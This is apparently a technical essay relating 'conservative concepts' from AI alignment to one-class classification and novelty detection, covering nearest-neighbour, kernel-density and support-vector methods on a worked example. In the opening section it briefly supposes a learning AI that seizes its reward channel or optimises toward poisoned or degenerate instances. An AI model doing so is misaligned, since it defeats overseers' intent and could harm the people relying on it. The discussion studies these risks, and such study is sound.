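# One-class classification and novelty detection as models of conservative concepts

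## What a conservative concept is and how one-class classification restates it

A conservative concept is a concept learned from examples that covers its positive examples, the observed instances of the concept, with a fairly simple rule and accepts as little else as possible. The phrase comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their operators intend. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in an online reference work, introduces the idea with a guessing game. Someone thinks of a numerical concept and, when asked, says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are instances and that 4, 14 and 28 are not.

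At least four rules fit all seven answers. "All odd numbers" is the simplest, but it also accepts −1 and 9 to the power of 999, which have little in common with 3 and 19 besides being odd. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and accepts nine numbers. "All prime numbers between 3 and 19" is slightly more complicated and accepts seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" accepts four. It is the most conservative rule that fits the answers, but it is just a list and will never accept another number. The concept sought in the Arbital article lies somewhere between the first rule and the last.

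### Burritos and screwdrivers

An overly broad concept may do little harm in a system that only sorts the objects it is given, because few of them will be strange. But a system that makes things chooses from everything its concept accepts, and it will tend to choose whatever is easiest to make or scores highest on some other criterion. Arbital describes a very early proposal to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of good outcomes. The simplest concept that separates smiles from everything else in the training data might also accept tiny molecular smiley faces, and the available matter would yield far more of those than of people. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the general problem. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables and its objective depends on only *k* of them, it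 will often set the unconstrained ones to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about.

Arbital's burrito problem is to have an AI make a burrito that really is a burrito and is safe to eat. Suppose the AI learns from five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates them may accept a burrito containing botulinum toxin, since none of the negative examples contained any. Adding a burrito with botulinum to the negatives may exclude that toxin but not ricin, and adding one with ricin may still not exclude radioactive iodine. The hope is that a narrow rule around the positive examples would exclude all of these poisons without anyone having to list them, because none of those examples is poisonous. But the rule must also accept a sixth burrito that is not a molecular copy of any of the first five. It also has to classify the burritos themselves rather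 than pictures of them, since a safe burrito and a poisoned one can look the same to a camera.

Taylor and colleagues make the same point with screwdrivers. An AI system receives detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and its task is to produce a screwdriver. It should learn neither the simplest concept nor the minimal one. The simplest may include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper and easier to make. The minimal one includes only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the scans, so the system may report that it cannot make a screwdriver at all, because it cannot duplicate any of them to the precision of the scan.

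Even 10,000 negative examples help to train an ordinary two-class classifier only if they represent the negatives that the system will meet later. When a system searches for the object that its classifier rates most highly, the negatives that matter are edge cases, and the training set usually has few of those. Adding some correctly labelled edge cases does not solve the problem, because many models then have others of the same kind.

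Christiano (2016), another alignment researcher, doubted that anyone needs to work on conservative concepts directly. He felt hopeless about the case where designers hope that the system will extend "burrito" to new cases as they intended. But "burrito" could instead mean whatever some actual judging process would call a burrito, given enough time. A learner rewarded by that judge does well by producing things that are definitely burritos, so if that narrow concept is easy to learn, the learner will behave well without special help. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked where such a judge would come from, given that the learner might seize the reward channel or use a poison unknown to the judge's builders. Christiano answered that the judge may need to be only modestly more powerful than the learner. If it checks about 1% of the burritos, it can use fifty times the learner's resources on each one it checks.

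They differ on whether anyone can reliably judge new objects, including bad ones. If someone can, Christiano's case for leaving the matter to the learner looks strong. The methods in the rest of this literature are for cases where nobody can.

### Is there a definite thing to look for?

The burrito and screwdriver examples illustrate what we want from a conservative concept, but it is not obvious that any definite mathematical object fits that description. Taylor and colleagues were unsure what would count as a reasonable conservative concept. They were even unsure whether concepts that are neither maximally small nor maximally simple form a natural kind, meaning a category whose members share a common nature, rather than just a label for our intuitions.

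They do offer one candidate definition, which is the set of instances that are unambiguously positive given the training data. Its exact counterpart in learning theory is the *closure*. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) defines the *version space* as all the permitted rules that accept every observed positive example, and the closure as the set of points that all of those rules accept. If one of the permitted rules is correct, every point in the closure is certain to be an instance.

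In the number example, each of the four rules contains the next, so all four accept only 3, 5, 13 and 19. The closure is therefore the bare list, which admits no new instances. If the learner may not use bare lists, the closure grows to the primes from 3 to 19, adding 7, 11 and 17. The examples are the same in both cases, so the new instances come entirely from a decision, made before the learner saw any data, about which rules to allow. Every method of drawing a tight boundary requires some decision of this kind, though often in a less visible form, such as a distance or a penalty.

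For practical help Taylor and colleagues point to anomaly detection, the task of spotting data points that do not belong with the rest. They name Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, in *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection*, who set out to analyse how much data such a detector needs and remarked on how little theory existed on the question. A few alignment writers then took up the link. Taylor's *Conservative classifiers* (2016) describes a system that either uses its classifier on a point *x* or abstains and, say, asks a human. It uses the classifier with probability

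$$\min\{1,\; d \cdot p_{\text{train}}(x)/p_{\text{test}}(x)\},$$

where the two *p*'s are the probabilities of meeting *x* in training and in later use, and the constant *d* balances the cost of mistakes against the cost of abstaining. The system therefore mostly abstains on points that are much more probable in use than they were in training. *Open-Category Classification*, a post from 2018, starts from a remark in a talk by Yudkowsky that the rule for burritos should cover "as little area as possible" and still leave space for a new one. It observes that a two-class classifier cuts the whole space of possible inputs into two parts, both far too large, and proposes to penalise a classifier for the volume it assigns to known classes as well as for its errors and its complexity.

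### The task without negative examples

By then, researchers had been working on almost exactly this problem for years. A one-class classifier learns to accept or reject new points from positive examples only, or almost only. Khan and Madden (2013), in *One-Class Classification*, say it is usually used because the negative class is absent, poorly sampled or not well defined. All three are true of non-burritos. Tax (2001), in *One-class classification*, a thesis subtitled as a study of concept learning "in the absence of counter-examples", describes the task as drawing a boundary that accepts as many positive instances as possible while minimising the chance of accepting anything else. Other authors call the problem novelty detection or outlier detection, depending on the application. One of Tax's applications is monitoring a water pump, where an engineer would have to damage the pump in every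 possible way to collect negative examples.

This kind of classifier works on measurements. If each object has *d* of them (width, weight, colour and so on), each object becomes a point in a *d*-dimensional *feature space*. Tax assumes that points close together in this space represent similar objects. Without that assumption, we could infer nothing from a few examples about the points around them. He illustrates the two kinds of classifier with apples and pears. A two-class classifier draws a line between the fruits and has to call every object an apple or a pear, even one far from both groups. A one-class classifier draws a closed boundary around all the fruit and can reject objects outside it, such as mud.

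Stating the aim exactly requires two terms from statistics. A *probability distribution* gives, for each region of the feature space, the probability that the next instance falls there. The *density* at a point is the probability per unit of volume close to that point, so adding up (integrating) the density over a region gives the region's probability. If half of all instances fall evenly between 1.0 and 1.4 on a line, the density there is 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25, which can exceed 1 because a density is not a probability.

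Most methods compute a score for each point, either its distance from the positive examples or its resemblance to them, and then apply a threshold. The points that pass make up the *accepted region*. Call that region *A*, let *P* be the distribution of true instances and let *Q* be the distribution of everything else the classifier will meet. It can go wrong in two ways:

- **False rejection** is rejecting a true instance. Its rate is 1 − *P*(*A*).
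- **False acceptance** is accepting something that is not an instance. Its rate is *Q*(*A*).

The first rate can be estimated from further positive examples. If the classifier rejects 5 out of 100 fresh ones, the rate is somewhere near 5%. No number of positive examples yields an estimate of the second rate, because they carry no information about *Q*, as a later section proves. Tax describes the same asymmetry geometrically. In two-class problems, examples on both sides hold the boundary in place, but with one class there are examples only on the inside, so it is hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit in any given direction. Ben-David and colleagues cite a remark by Leslie Valiant, the founder of this branch of learning theory, that one can reasonably discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed but may prefer not to discuss the distribution for non-elephants.

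This bears on a question that readers put to Arbital: is a conservative concept anything more than a simple classifier that tries hard to avoid false acceptance? One of them wrote the idea down as a quantity to minimise, in effect

$$100(1-\lambda)\,Q(A) + (1-\lambda)\,(1-P(A)) + \lambda \cdot \text{complexity},$$

where λ sets how much simplicity counts. As a statement of the aim this seems fair enough. But nobody can compute the first term from positive examples, and it carries a hundred times the weight of the second.

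So one-class methods replace it with something computable. Tax assumes that non-instances are spread uniformly over the part of the feature space under consideration. *Q*(*A*) is then proportional to the volume of *A*, and the best region is the smallest one that still covers the positive examples. He notes that a different *Q* would favour a different region, and that nobody can check the assumption without some negative examples. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes the usual procedure as fixing a tolerable rate of false rejection in advance, then minimising false acceptance. In the ideal case, the result is a density level set, which contains all the points where the density is at least a given value.

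For a system that makes things, even a known rate of false acceptance would not be fully reassuring, because the rate is an average over *Q* and an optimiser searches for extremes. Arbital concedes that a simple and conservative concept may still include some dangerous instances, and that strong optimisation could seek them out. A small accepted region leaves fewer such instances to find, but does not guarantee that there are none.

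### Three tests and six points

Three tests apply to every method, whatever its origin:

1. It covers the positive examples, or nearly all of them.
2. It accepts little else. With volume as the yardstick this is *tightness*: how little volume the accepted region has for the share of positive examples it covers.
3. It admits new instances.

Any one of these is easy to pass alone. A rule that accepts everything passes the first and third, and an empty region passes the second. A commenter on *Open-Category Classification* suggested multiplying the classifier's error by its volume. He noticed that a classifier that accepts nothing has zero volume, so the product is zero however many examples it rejects.

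A small data set shows how the tests conflict. It has one feature, so the feature space is a line, and its positive examples are at 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4. The three points to judge are 2.7, in the middle of the gap; 4.8, a little beyond the last example; and 9, far from all the examples. Volume on a line is length. The last column of the table gives a rough measure of false rejection, found by leaving out one example, redrawing the region from the other five, and checking whether the new region contains the one left out.

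| Accepted region | Total length | Accepts 2.7? | Accepts 4.8? | Accepts 9? | Left-out examples rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole line | infinite | yes | yes | yes | 0 of 6 |
| One interval, 1.0 to 4.4 | 3.4 | yes | no | no | 2 of 6 |
| Two intervals, 1.0 to 1.4 and 4.0 to 4.4 | 0.8 | no | no | no | 4 of 6 |
| Six single points | 0 | no | no | no | 6 of 6 |

All four regions contain all six examples, so coverage of the training data cannot distinguish them. The six single points are the tightest possible region, but they are useless, like the bare list of four numbers and the screwdriver concept that allows no new screwdriver. If the instances have a density, a region of zero length has probability zero, so the classifier will reject every instance after training. The two intervals admit some new values, such as 1.3 and 4.1, but they end at the outermost examples. If an example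 at either end of a cluster is left out and the region is redrawn without it, the new region rejects that example.

From one row to the next, the region gets tighter and false rejections increase, but a tighter region need not produce more false rejections. Widening each of the two intervals by 0.2 at both ends, the spacing between neighbouring examples, gives a total length of 1.6, less than half that of the single interval. The redrawn region accepts every left-out example, if only just, so it does better than the single interval on both tightness and false rejections. It still rejects 4.8, which a margin of 0.4 would accept, at a total length of 2.4. With a margin of 1.3, the two intervals meet and the region also accepts 2.7. The six examples cannot determine whether 2.7 is an instance, so they cannot determine the right margin either.

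## Accept what lies near an example: nearest neighbours and kernel density estimation

The simplest way to set the margin is to fix a distance and accept any object within that distance of an example. This requires no guess about the shape of the concept, so it works whether the examples form two clusters, twenty, or a ring. If someone doubts an acceptance, we can point to the example that justified it. The rule never extrapolates beyond the chosen distance, so it rejects a burrito containing an unforeseen poison, provided the poison changes the burrito's features enough to put it outside that distance from every safe example. Its main assumption, which Tax also made, is that nearby points represent similar objects.

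### A ball around every example

Devroye and Wise (1980), in *Detection of Abnormal Behavior Via Nonparametric Estimation of the Support*, made this idea into a statistical estimator. Given examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the accepted region is

$$A = \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} B(x_i, r),$$

where the ball $B(x_i, r)$ contains every point within distance $r$ of $x_i$. On a line, a ball is an interval of length $2r$. With a radius of 0.5, the six-point example gives two intervals, from 0.5 to 1.9 and from 3.5 to 4.9, with a total length of 2.8. The region excludes 2.7, which is 1.3 from the nearest example, and 9, which is 4.6 away. It includes 4.8, only 0.4 beyond the last example.

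The union of balls estimates the *support*, roughly the region where instances can occur at all. Calder, Park and Slepčev (2021) state in *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* that this estimate succeeds when the radius shrinks to zero as the number of examples *n* grows, but more slowly than $n^{-1/d}$, where *d* is the number of features. If the radius did not shrink to zero, the region would always extend beyond the support, and if it shrank too fast, the region would always have holes.

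Suppose *n* examples are drawn uniformly from an interval of length 1 and the radius is 1/*n*. Then a ball around a typical point contains two examples on average, however large *n* is. The chance that it contains none is about $e^{-2}$, so the region still misses about 14% of the support as *n* grows. With a radius of $1/\sqrt{n}$, the average is 20 examples when *n* is 100 and 200 when *n* is 10,000, so the missed share of the support shrinks towards zero.

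This guarantee helps very little in choosing a radius for a given data set. For data on a line, radii of $5/\sqrt{n}$ and $500/\sqrt{n}$ both satisfy the condition.

The support can also be the wrong target. A normal distribution's support is the whole line, so an estimator that converges to the support will eventually accept everything. Every example also gets a ball, even if it was mislabelled. A seventh example at 9, added by mistake, would make the region accept everything from 8.5 to 9.5. *DBSCAN* (2017), a paper on a clustering algorithm of that name, analyses a version that draws balls only around examples in dense neighbourhoods. The union of these balls estimates a density level set, and does so at the best possible rate if the radius is suitable. In the six-point example, requiring at least one other example within 0.5 would remove the ball at 9 and keep the other six.

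Checking whether a point is in the region takes only the distance to the nearest example. Describing the whole region is harder. Calder and colleagues point out that the usual way to find the examples whose balls form the boundary involves dividing the space into simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts), whose number can grow like $n^{\lceil d/2 \rceil}$.

### Distance to the *k*th neighbour

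A detector can fix *k* and score a point by the distance to its *k*th nearest example, instead of fixing a radius *r* and counting the examples within it. The two approaches are linked because at least *k* examples lie within *r* of a point exactly when its *k*th nearest example is no further away than *r*. The detector in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) ranks a new point by the share of examples whose own *k*th-neighbour distance is at least as large as the new point's, and rejects the point if that share is below a chosen level.

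With *k* = 2, each of the six examples is 0.2 or 0.4 from its second nearest neighbour. The points 2.7, 4.8 and 9 are 1.3, 0.6 and 4.8 from theirs. All three have a rank of zero, so the detector rejects them. If we accept every point whose distance is at most 0.4, the accepted region has a total length of 1.6.

With *k* = 3, the detector wrongly rates the middle of the gap as more typical than any of the examples. Each example has only two others in its cluster, so its third neighbour is in the other cluster, between 2.6 and 3.0 away. The third neighbour of 2.7, the point in the middle of the gap, is only 1.5 away, so that point gets a perfect rank. A threshold of 3.0, the largest third-neighbour distance among the examples, gives a single interval from −1.6 to 7.0. So *k* determines how many examples make a cluster, and a detector with too large a *k* will accept the gaps between small clusters.

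Gu and Akoglu (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, found in extensive simulations that these simple nearest-neighbour methods compare favourably with some of the leading detectors. They also proved finite-sample error bounds using a generalisation of these distances. Their analysis allows some of the data to come from another distribution, which is more realistic than assuming a perfectly clean set of positives, but it still requires mild assumptions about the geometry of the distribution.

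### Letting the margin vary

A single distance threshold can fail when clusters differ in density. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with 400 objects in a loose cluster, 100 in a dense one, and a stray object just outside the dense one. If the stray is closer to the dense cluster than the objects in the loose cluster are to one another, any threshold small enough to exclude the stray also excludes the whole loose cluster.

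Their *local outlier factor* compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Let $d_k(o)$ be the distance from an object *o* to its *k*th nearest neighbour, and let $N_k(p)$ be the *k* nearest neighbours of a point *p*. The calculation has three steps:

1. The *reachability distance* from *p* to *o* is the larger of $d_k(o)$ and the actual distance between them. This stops very small distances from dominating the result.
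2. The *local reachability density* of *p*, written lrd(*p*), is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from *p* to its *k* neighbours.
3. The local outlier factor is the average density of the neighbours divided by the density of *p*:

$$\mathrm{LOF}(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{\mathrm{lrd}(o)}{\mathrm{lrd}(p)}.$$

Breunig and colleagues prove that the factor is close to 1 for objects deep inside a cluster of fairly even density. They designed the factor to rank the objects in a data set, but it can also score a new point against a set of examples. With *k* = 2, the six examples have factors between 0.88 and 1.33. The factor is 1.46 for the new point 4.8, 4.33 for 2.7 and 13.7 for 9. Any cutoff between 1.46 and 4.33 accepts 4.8 and rejects 2.7 and 9, as balls of radius 0.5 do.

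Six examples are too few for this method. Breunig and colleagues advise a *k* of at least 10, because the factor fluctuates by chance at smaller values, and they suggest computing it over a range of *k* and keeping the maximum. In one of their data sets, with clusters of 10, 35 and 500 objects, the objects in the cluster of 35 start to count as outliers once *k* reaches 45. The user has to decide whether to treat those 35 objects as a small cluster or as outliers.

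The varying margin has both a benefit and a drawback for a conservative concept, because the factor depends on ratios of distances, not on their absolute size. Suppose the upper three examples were at 40, 42 and 44 instead of 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4. Then 48 would score 1.46, exactly as 4.8 did, although it is 4 units beyond the nearest example instead of 0.4. The wider margin may be justified, because widely spaced examples are evidence that the concept varies more there. But they are also weaker evidence about the space between and around them, and the method accepts the largest regions where examples are sparsest.

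### Smoothing the examples into a density

A ball treats everything inside it alike. A kernel density estimate instead places a small hump over each example and adds the humps up. The formula, which Cadre, in *Kernel Estimation of Density Level Sets*, gives for any number of features *d*, is

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right).$$

The *kernel K* is a probability density that gives the hump its shape, and the *bandwidth h* sets its width. If *K* is constant up to distance 1 and zero beyond, the estimate is proportional to the number of examples within *h* of *x*. Accepting every point with at least one example that close gives the union of balls again. A common, smoother choice is the normal curve, which on a line is $K(u) = e^{-u^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$.

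The accepted region contains the points where $\hat f(x)$ is at least some threshold. Doss and Weng (2018), in *Bandwidth selection for kernel density estimators of multivariate level sets*, distinguish between fixing this density level directly and fixing the share of probability the region should hold, then working out the level from that. The share is easier to interpret, but using it adds a source of error because the level must also be estimated from the data.

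The table shows the six-point example with a normal kernel and a threshold at which the region holds 95% of the estimated probability.

| Bandwidth | Density at 2.7 | Density at 4.8 | Density at 9 | Threshold | Accepted region | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0000000004 | 0.049 | practically 0 | 0.125 | 0.70 to 1.70 and 3.70 to 4.70 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.132 | 0.166 | 0.000003 | 0.051 | −0.47 to 5.87 | 6.3 |

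The narrow bandwidth rejects all three test points. The wide one merges the clusters and accepts 2.7 and 4.8. It rejects 9, but a bandwidth of 3 would accept it. Each of these regions holds 95% of the *estimated* distribution, which a wide kernel spreads well beyond the examples.

Real data can also produce a region in two pieces. Samworth and Wand (2010), in *Asymptotics and optimal bandwidth selection for highest density region estimation*, applied the method to ten years of daily maximum temperatures in Melbourne. When today's maximum is between 30 and 40 degrees, tomorrow's tends to fall into one of two separate ranges. A single interval covering both would also accept the less likely temperatures between them.

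All the regions in this family are closed in the sense that Tax wanted: none of them runs off to infinity, as one side of a two-class boundary can. For a kernel estimate this requires a kernel that falls to zero with distance and a threshold above zero. With the normal kernel on a line, a point at distance *r* from its nearest example has a density of at most $e^{-r^2/2h^2}/(h\sqrt{2\pi})$. If the threshold is *t*, every accepted point therefore satisfies

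$$r \le h\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1}{t\,h\sqrt{2\pi}}}.$$

This limit is 0.47 for the narrow bandwidth in the table and 2.03 for the wide one. So a kernel region always fits inside some union of balls.

With the kernel and the share fixed, the bandwidth alone sets how conservative the region is. The rule for the threshold also matters. If we lower the threshold only to the density at the least dense example, the total length is 0.8 with the narrow bandwidth and about 1.0 with the wide one, so the difference almost disappears. But this rule makes the region look better on the training data than it will be on new instances, because each example raises the density at its own position.

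### Choosing the bandwidth

The same effect rules out an obvious way to choose *h*, which is to maximise the density that the estimate assigns to the examples. As *h* goes to zero, each example sits on an ever taller spike of its own, and the optimum is the useless bare list. *Leave-one-out likelihood* avoids this by leaving each example out when computing the density at its position. It picks the *h* that maximises

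$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \hat f_{-i}(x_i),$$

where $\hat f_{-i}$ is the estimate from all the examples except $x_i$. For the six points this gives a bandwidth of about 0.25. The 95% region then has a total length of 2.3 and ends at 4.78, so it rejects 4.8 by a hair.

Rules of thumb are quicker. *Bandwidth selection*, a chapter of an online statistics text, gives a famous one, $h \approx 1.06\,\hat\sigma\,n^{-1/5}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the smaller of two estimates of the spread of the data. Here it gives a bandwidth of about 1.22, nearly five times the leave-one-out value, and the accepted region becomes a single interval about 7 long that includes the gap. The rule assumes that the data come from one normal distribution, but the spread here is mostly the distance between the two clusters. Anyone who uses the rule as a default for a conservative concept may accept a very large region without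 noticing.

*A Brief Survey of Bandwidth Selection for Density Estimation* (Jones, Marron and Sheather, 1996) reports that newer methods, including *plug-in* selectors, are far superior to both rules of thumb and the common least-squares form of cross-validation. A plug-in selector takes a formula for the ideal bandwidth and fills in its unknown quantities with estimates. But most of these methods are designed to estimate the whole density accurately. *An Asymptotically Efficient Solution to the Bandwidth Problem of Kernel Density Estimation* (Marron, 1985) shows that even a modified likelihood method ends up choosing the bandwidth that minimises the squared error of the density estimate.

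A one-class classifier doesn't need most of that accuracy, because it only has to determine which side of the threshold each point falls on. Qiao (2017), in *Asymptotics and Optimal Bandwidth Selection for Nonparametric Estimation of Density Level Sets*, plots a true density and two estimates of it, and the estimate that is closer overall gives the worse level set. Qiao proves that, with enough data, the error in the level set depends only on the density errors along its boundary, and that these errors matter more where the density is flatter. An error of 0.01 moves the boundary by about 0.1 units where the density falls by 0.1 per unit of distance, but by about a whole unit where it falls by only 0.01 per unit.

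Samworth and Wand show that the best bandwidth for estimating a density can be very different from the best one for estimating a region that holds most of the probability. They drew samples of 1,000 from a broad normal distribution with a sharp spike in the middle. A good density estimate needs a small bandwidth to follow the spike. But the edges of the region lie far out in the broad part, where a small bandwidth only adds noise, so a considerably larger bandwidth is best for the region. Their bandwidth selector for such regions did better than least-squares cross-validation when the region held 80% or 50% of the probability. It did worse for the 20% region, whose edges are on the spike, though with samples of 100,000 it did better there too. On ten test densities with samples of 1,000, it did better on the five simpler ones and worse on the five more intricate ones. Tailoring the bandwidth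 to the boundary seems to help, but not reliably on small samples, and a conservative concept may have to be learned from very few examples.

These selectors also differ in how they measure error. Samworth and Wand, like Doss and Weng, use the probability that a true instance falls where the estimated and true regions differ. Mistakenly accepting an empty gap therefore adds no error by itself, because no true instances fall there. In the six-point example, if the gap around 2.7 really is empty, including it affects the error only through whatever the region leaves out elsewhere to keep its share at 95%. Qiao instead weights each point by how far its true density is from the threshold, so accepting an empty gap does add error.

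Both criteria still treat false acceptance and false rejection symmetrically, whereas a conservative concept gives more weight to avoiding false acceptance. Someone who shares that priority has a reason to use a smaller bandwidth than either criterion gives. This will cause more false rejections, but we can at least estimate how many by testing on further positive examples.

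## Learn only the boundary: one-class support vector machines and support vector data description

A one-class classifier needs an accurate density only near its boundary, so perhaps it does not need a density at all. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, advised against solving a more general problem on the way to the one at hand. Two groups followed that advice in the late 1990s. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, 1999) proposed what is now called the one-class support vector machine. David Tax, whose thesis supplied much of the vocabulary used so far, developed support vector data description (SVDD) with Robert Duin. Their fullest account of the method is *Support Vector Data Description* (Tax and Duin, 2004). In their words, a good description covers the positive examples but "includes no superfluous space".

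*Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (2025) still recommends such methods because they learn an explicit boundary without strong assumptions about the distribution. But they do make assumptions about shape, which strongly affect how tight the boundary is.

### The smallest sphere

In its basic form, SVDD draws the smallest possible sphere around the examples. If the sphere had to contain all of them, one mislabelled example could inflate it enormously. So each example $x_i$ gets a *slack variable* $\xi_i$, the amount by which its squared distance from the centre may exceed the squared radius. The method chooses the centre *a*, the radius *R* and the slacks to solve

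$$\min_{R,a,\xi}\; R^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x_i-a\|^2 \le R^2+\xi_i,\;\; \xi_i\ge 0.$$

This is the *primal problem*. The constant *C* is the price of leaving an example outside. To solve it, we attach a multiplier $\alpha_i \ge 0$ to each distance constraint and set the derivatives to zero. That gives three conditions:

- the multipliers add up to 1;
- the centre is the weighted average $a = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$;
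- no multiplier exceeds *C*.

Substituting these back leaves the *dual problem*, which involves only the multipliers:

$$\max_\alpha\; \sum_i \alpha_i\,(x_i\cdot x_i) - \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,(x_i\cdot x_j).$$

Here $x\cdot y$ is the *inner product*, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The whole expression is the variance of the examples when example *i* has weight $\alpha_i$, so maximizing it places the weight as far out as the constraints allow. Examples strictly inside the sphere have weight 0, those outside it have weight *C*, and those on the surface can have any weight from 0 to *C*. The examples with positive weight are the *support vectors*, and deleting all the others would not change the sphere.

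On the six-point example, with no slack, half the weight goes to 1.0 and half to 4.4. The sphere is then an interval centred on 2.7 with a radius of 1.7. So the method accepts the middle of the gap and scores it as the most typical value.

More slack does not help. With *C* = 1/4, at least four examples must share the weight, and these are 1.0, 1.2, 4.2 and 4.4. The centre is still 2.7, and any radius from 1.3 to 1.5 is equally good. The sphere now excludes the outermost examples but still includes the gap. *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description*, by Chang, Lee and Lin, corrected the original derivation, which could fail when the radius was zero, and worked out what happens at extreme values of *C*. If *C* is above 1, the solution is the same as with no slack. If *C* is below 1/*n*, the radius is zero and the method accepts only the mean of the examples, which is 2.7 for the six points.

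### Kernels

To get more flexible shapes than spheres, we can map every point *x* to a point $\varphi(x)$ in another space, usually with more dimensions, and draw the sphere there. The dual problem and the distance from a new point to the centre depend on the examples only through inner products, so we don't have to compute the mapped points. We only need a *kernel*, a function $k(x,y)$ that gives the inner product $\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(y)$ directly. For single numbers, for example, $(1+xy)^2$ is the inner product of $(1,\sqrt2x,x^2)$ and $(1,\sqrt2y,y^2)$.

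A sphere in the mapped space can correspond to a complicated shape among the original measurements, but that shape need not be tight. Suppose we use $(1+xy)^2$ on the six-point example with no slack. The smallest sphere in the mapped space contains everything from 1.0 to 4.4, including the gap, and also everything from −3.64 to −1.76, which is far from any example. This happens because the mapped line is a curve that passes through the sphere twice. Tax and Duin found the same fault in two dimensions, where polynomial kernels like this one can accept large empty areas.

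They preferred the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/s^2},$$

which is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. The width *s* plays the part that the bandwidth *h* played for kernel densities, and the two match when *s* = $\sqrt2\,h$.

### A plane instead of a sphere

The one-class support vector machine looks different at first. It maps the examples in the same way, then looks for a flat surface (a *hyperplane*) that separates them from the origin of the mapped space, as far from the origin as possible:

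$$\min_{w,\xi,\rho}\; \tfrac12\|w\|^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i\xi_i-\rho \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\varphi(x_i)\ge\rho-\xi_i,\;\;\xi_i\ge0.$$

The vector *w* gives the direction of the hyperplane, and $\rho/\|w\|$ is its distance from the origin. The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, replaces *C*, with *C* = 1/(ν*n*). The same steps as before give $w=\sum_i\alpha_i\varphi(x_i)$ and the dual

$$\min_\alpha\;\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\alpha_i\le\frac{1}{\nu n},\;\;\sum_i\alpha_i=1.$$

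The classifier accepts *x* if

$$\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)\ge\rho.$$

The threshold ρ comes out of the solution, because any support vector whose weight is below the maximum must lie exactly on the boundary.

For a kernel that depends only on *x* − *y*, such as the Gaussian, the two methods give the same region. Since $k(x,x)$ is then the same for every *x* and the weights add up to 1, the first sum in the SVDD dual is constant, which leaves the problem just above. *Support Vector Novelty Detection* (Weinstein, 2009), a set of seminar slides that reproduces parts of the journal version, includes a geometric explanation. Because $k(x,x)$ is constant, all the mapped points lie on a sphere centered at the origin. The smallest ball containing the examples cuts a cap out of that sphere, and the hyperplane furthest from the origin cuts off the same cap.

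With other kernels, the two methods can give very different results. If we skip the mapping and use the plain inner product on the six-point example, the one-class support vector machine accepts every number from 1.0 upwards, including 9, while SVDD accepts nothing above 4.4.

### What ν controls

Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, the journal version of the 1999 report, prove what is usually known as the ν-property. Provided that ρ is not zero:

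1. ν is an upper bound on the fraction of training examples outside the region.
2. ν is a lower bound on the fraction of examples that are support vectors.
3. As the number of examples grows, both fractions converge to ν with probability 1, if the examples are independent draws from a distribution that gives no single point positive probability, and if the kernel is analytic (equal to its own power series) and not constant.

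The first two follow from the limits on the weights, which add up to 1 and can each be at most 1/(ν*n*). Every example outside the region has this maximum weight, so at most ν*n* examples can be outside. At least ν*n* examples must have nonzero weight, because the weights of any fewer could not add up to 1.

The bounds can be loose when there are few examples. On the six points with a Gaussian kernel of width 0.5 and ν = 0.5, four examples are support vectors with a weight of 1/4 each, and none lies outside. This satisfies both bounds, although one might expect ν = 0.5 to exclude half the examples.

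Schölkopf and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. They trained it with a Gaussian kernel on zeros alone, then tested it on new zeros and on the other nine digits.

| ν | Test zeros accepted | Other digits accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 0% |
| 5% | 91% | 7% |

So the method can learn to reject digits it has never seen, and ν controls the trade-off between the two kinds of error. Eliminating the 7% false acceptance rate meant rejecting more than half of the zeros that the looser setting had accepted. The rejection rates on new zeros, 56% and 9%, are also somewhat higher than ν, which bounds only the rate on the training examples. The researchers could measure the rates in the right-hand column only because they had the other digits to test on, and those rates don't cover letters, smudges or half a digit.

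### Kernel width and the shape of the region

The parameter ν sets how many examples the region leaves out, and the kernel width sets the region's shape. The table shows the six-point example with a Gaussian kernel and no slack.

| Width *s* | Support vectors | Accepted region | Total length | Accepts 2.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | the six examples, plus a sliver beside four of them | 0.03 | yes/no: no |
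| 0.5 | 4 | 1.0 to 1.4 and 4.0 to 4.4 | 0.8 | no |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 to 1.59 and 3.81 to 4.4 | 1.18 | no |
| 3 | 2 | 1.0 to 4.4 | 3.4 | yes |

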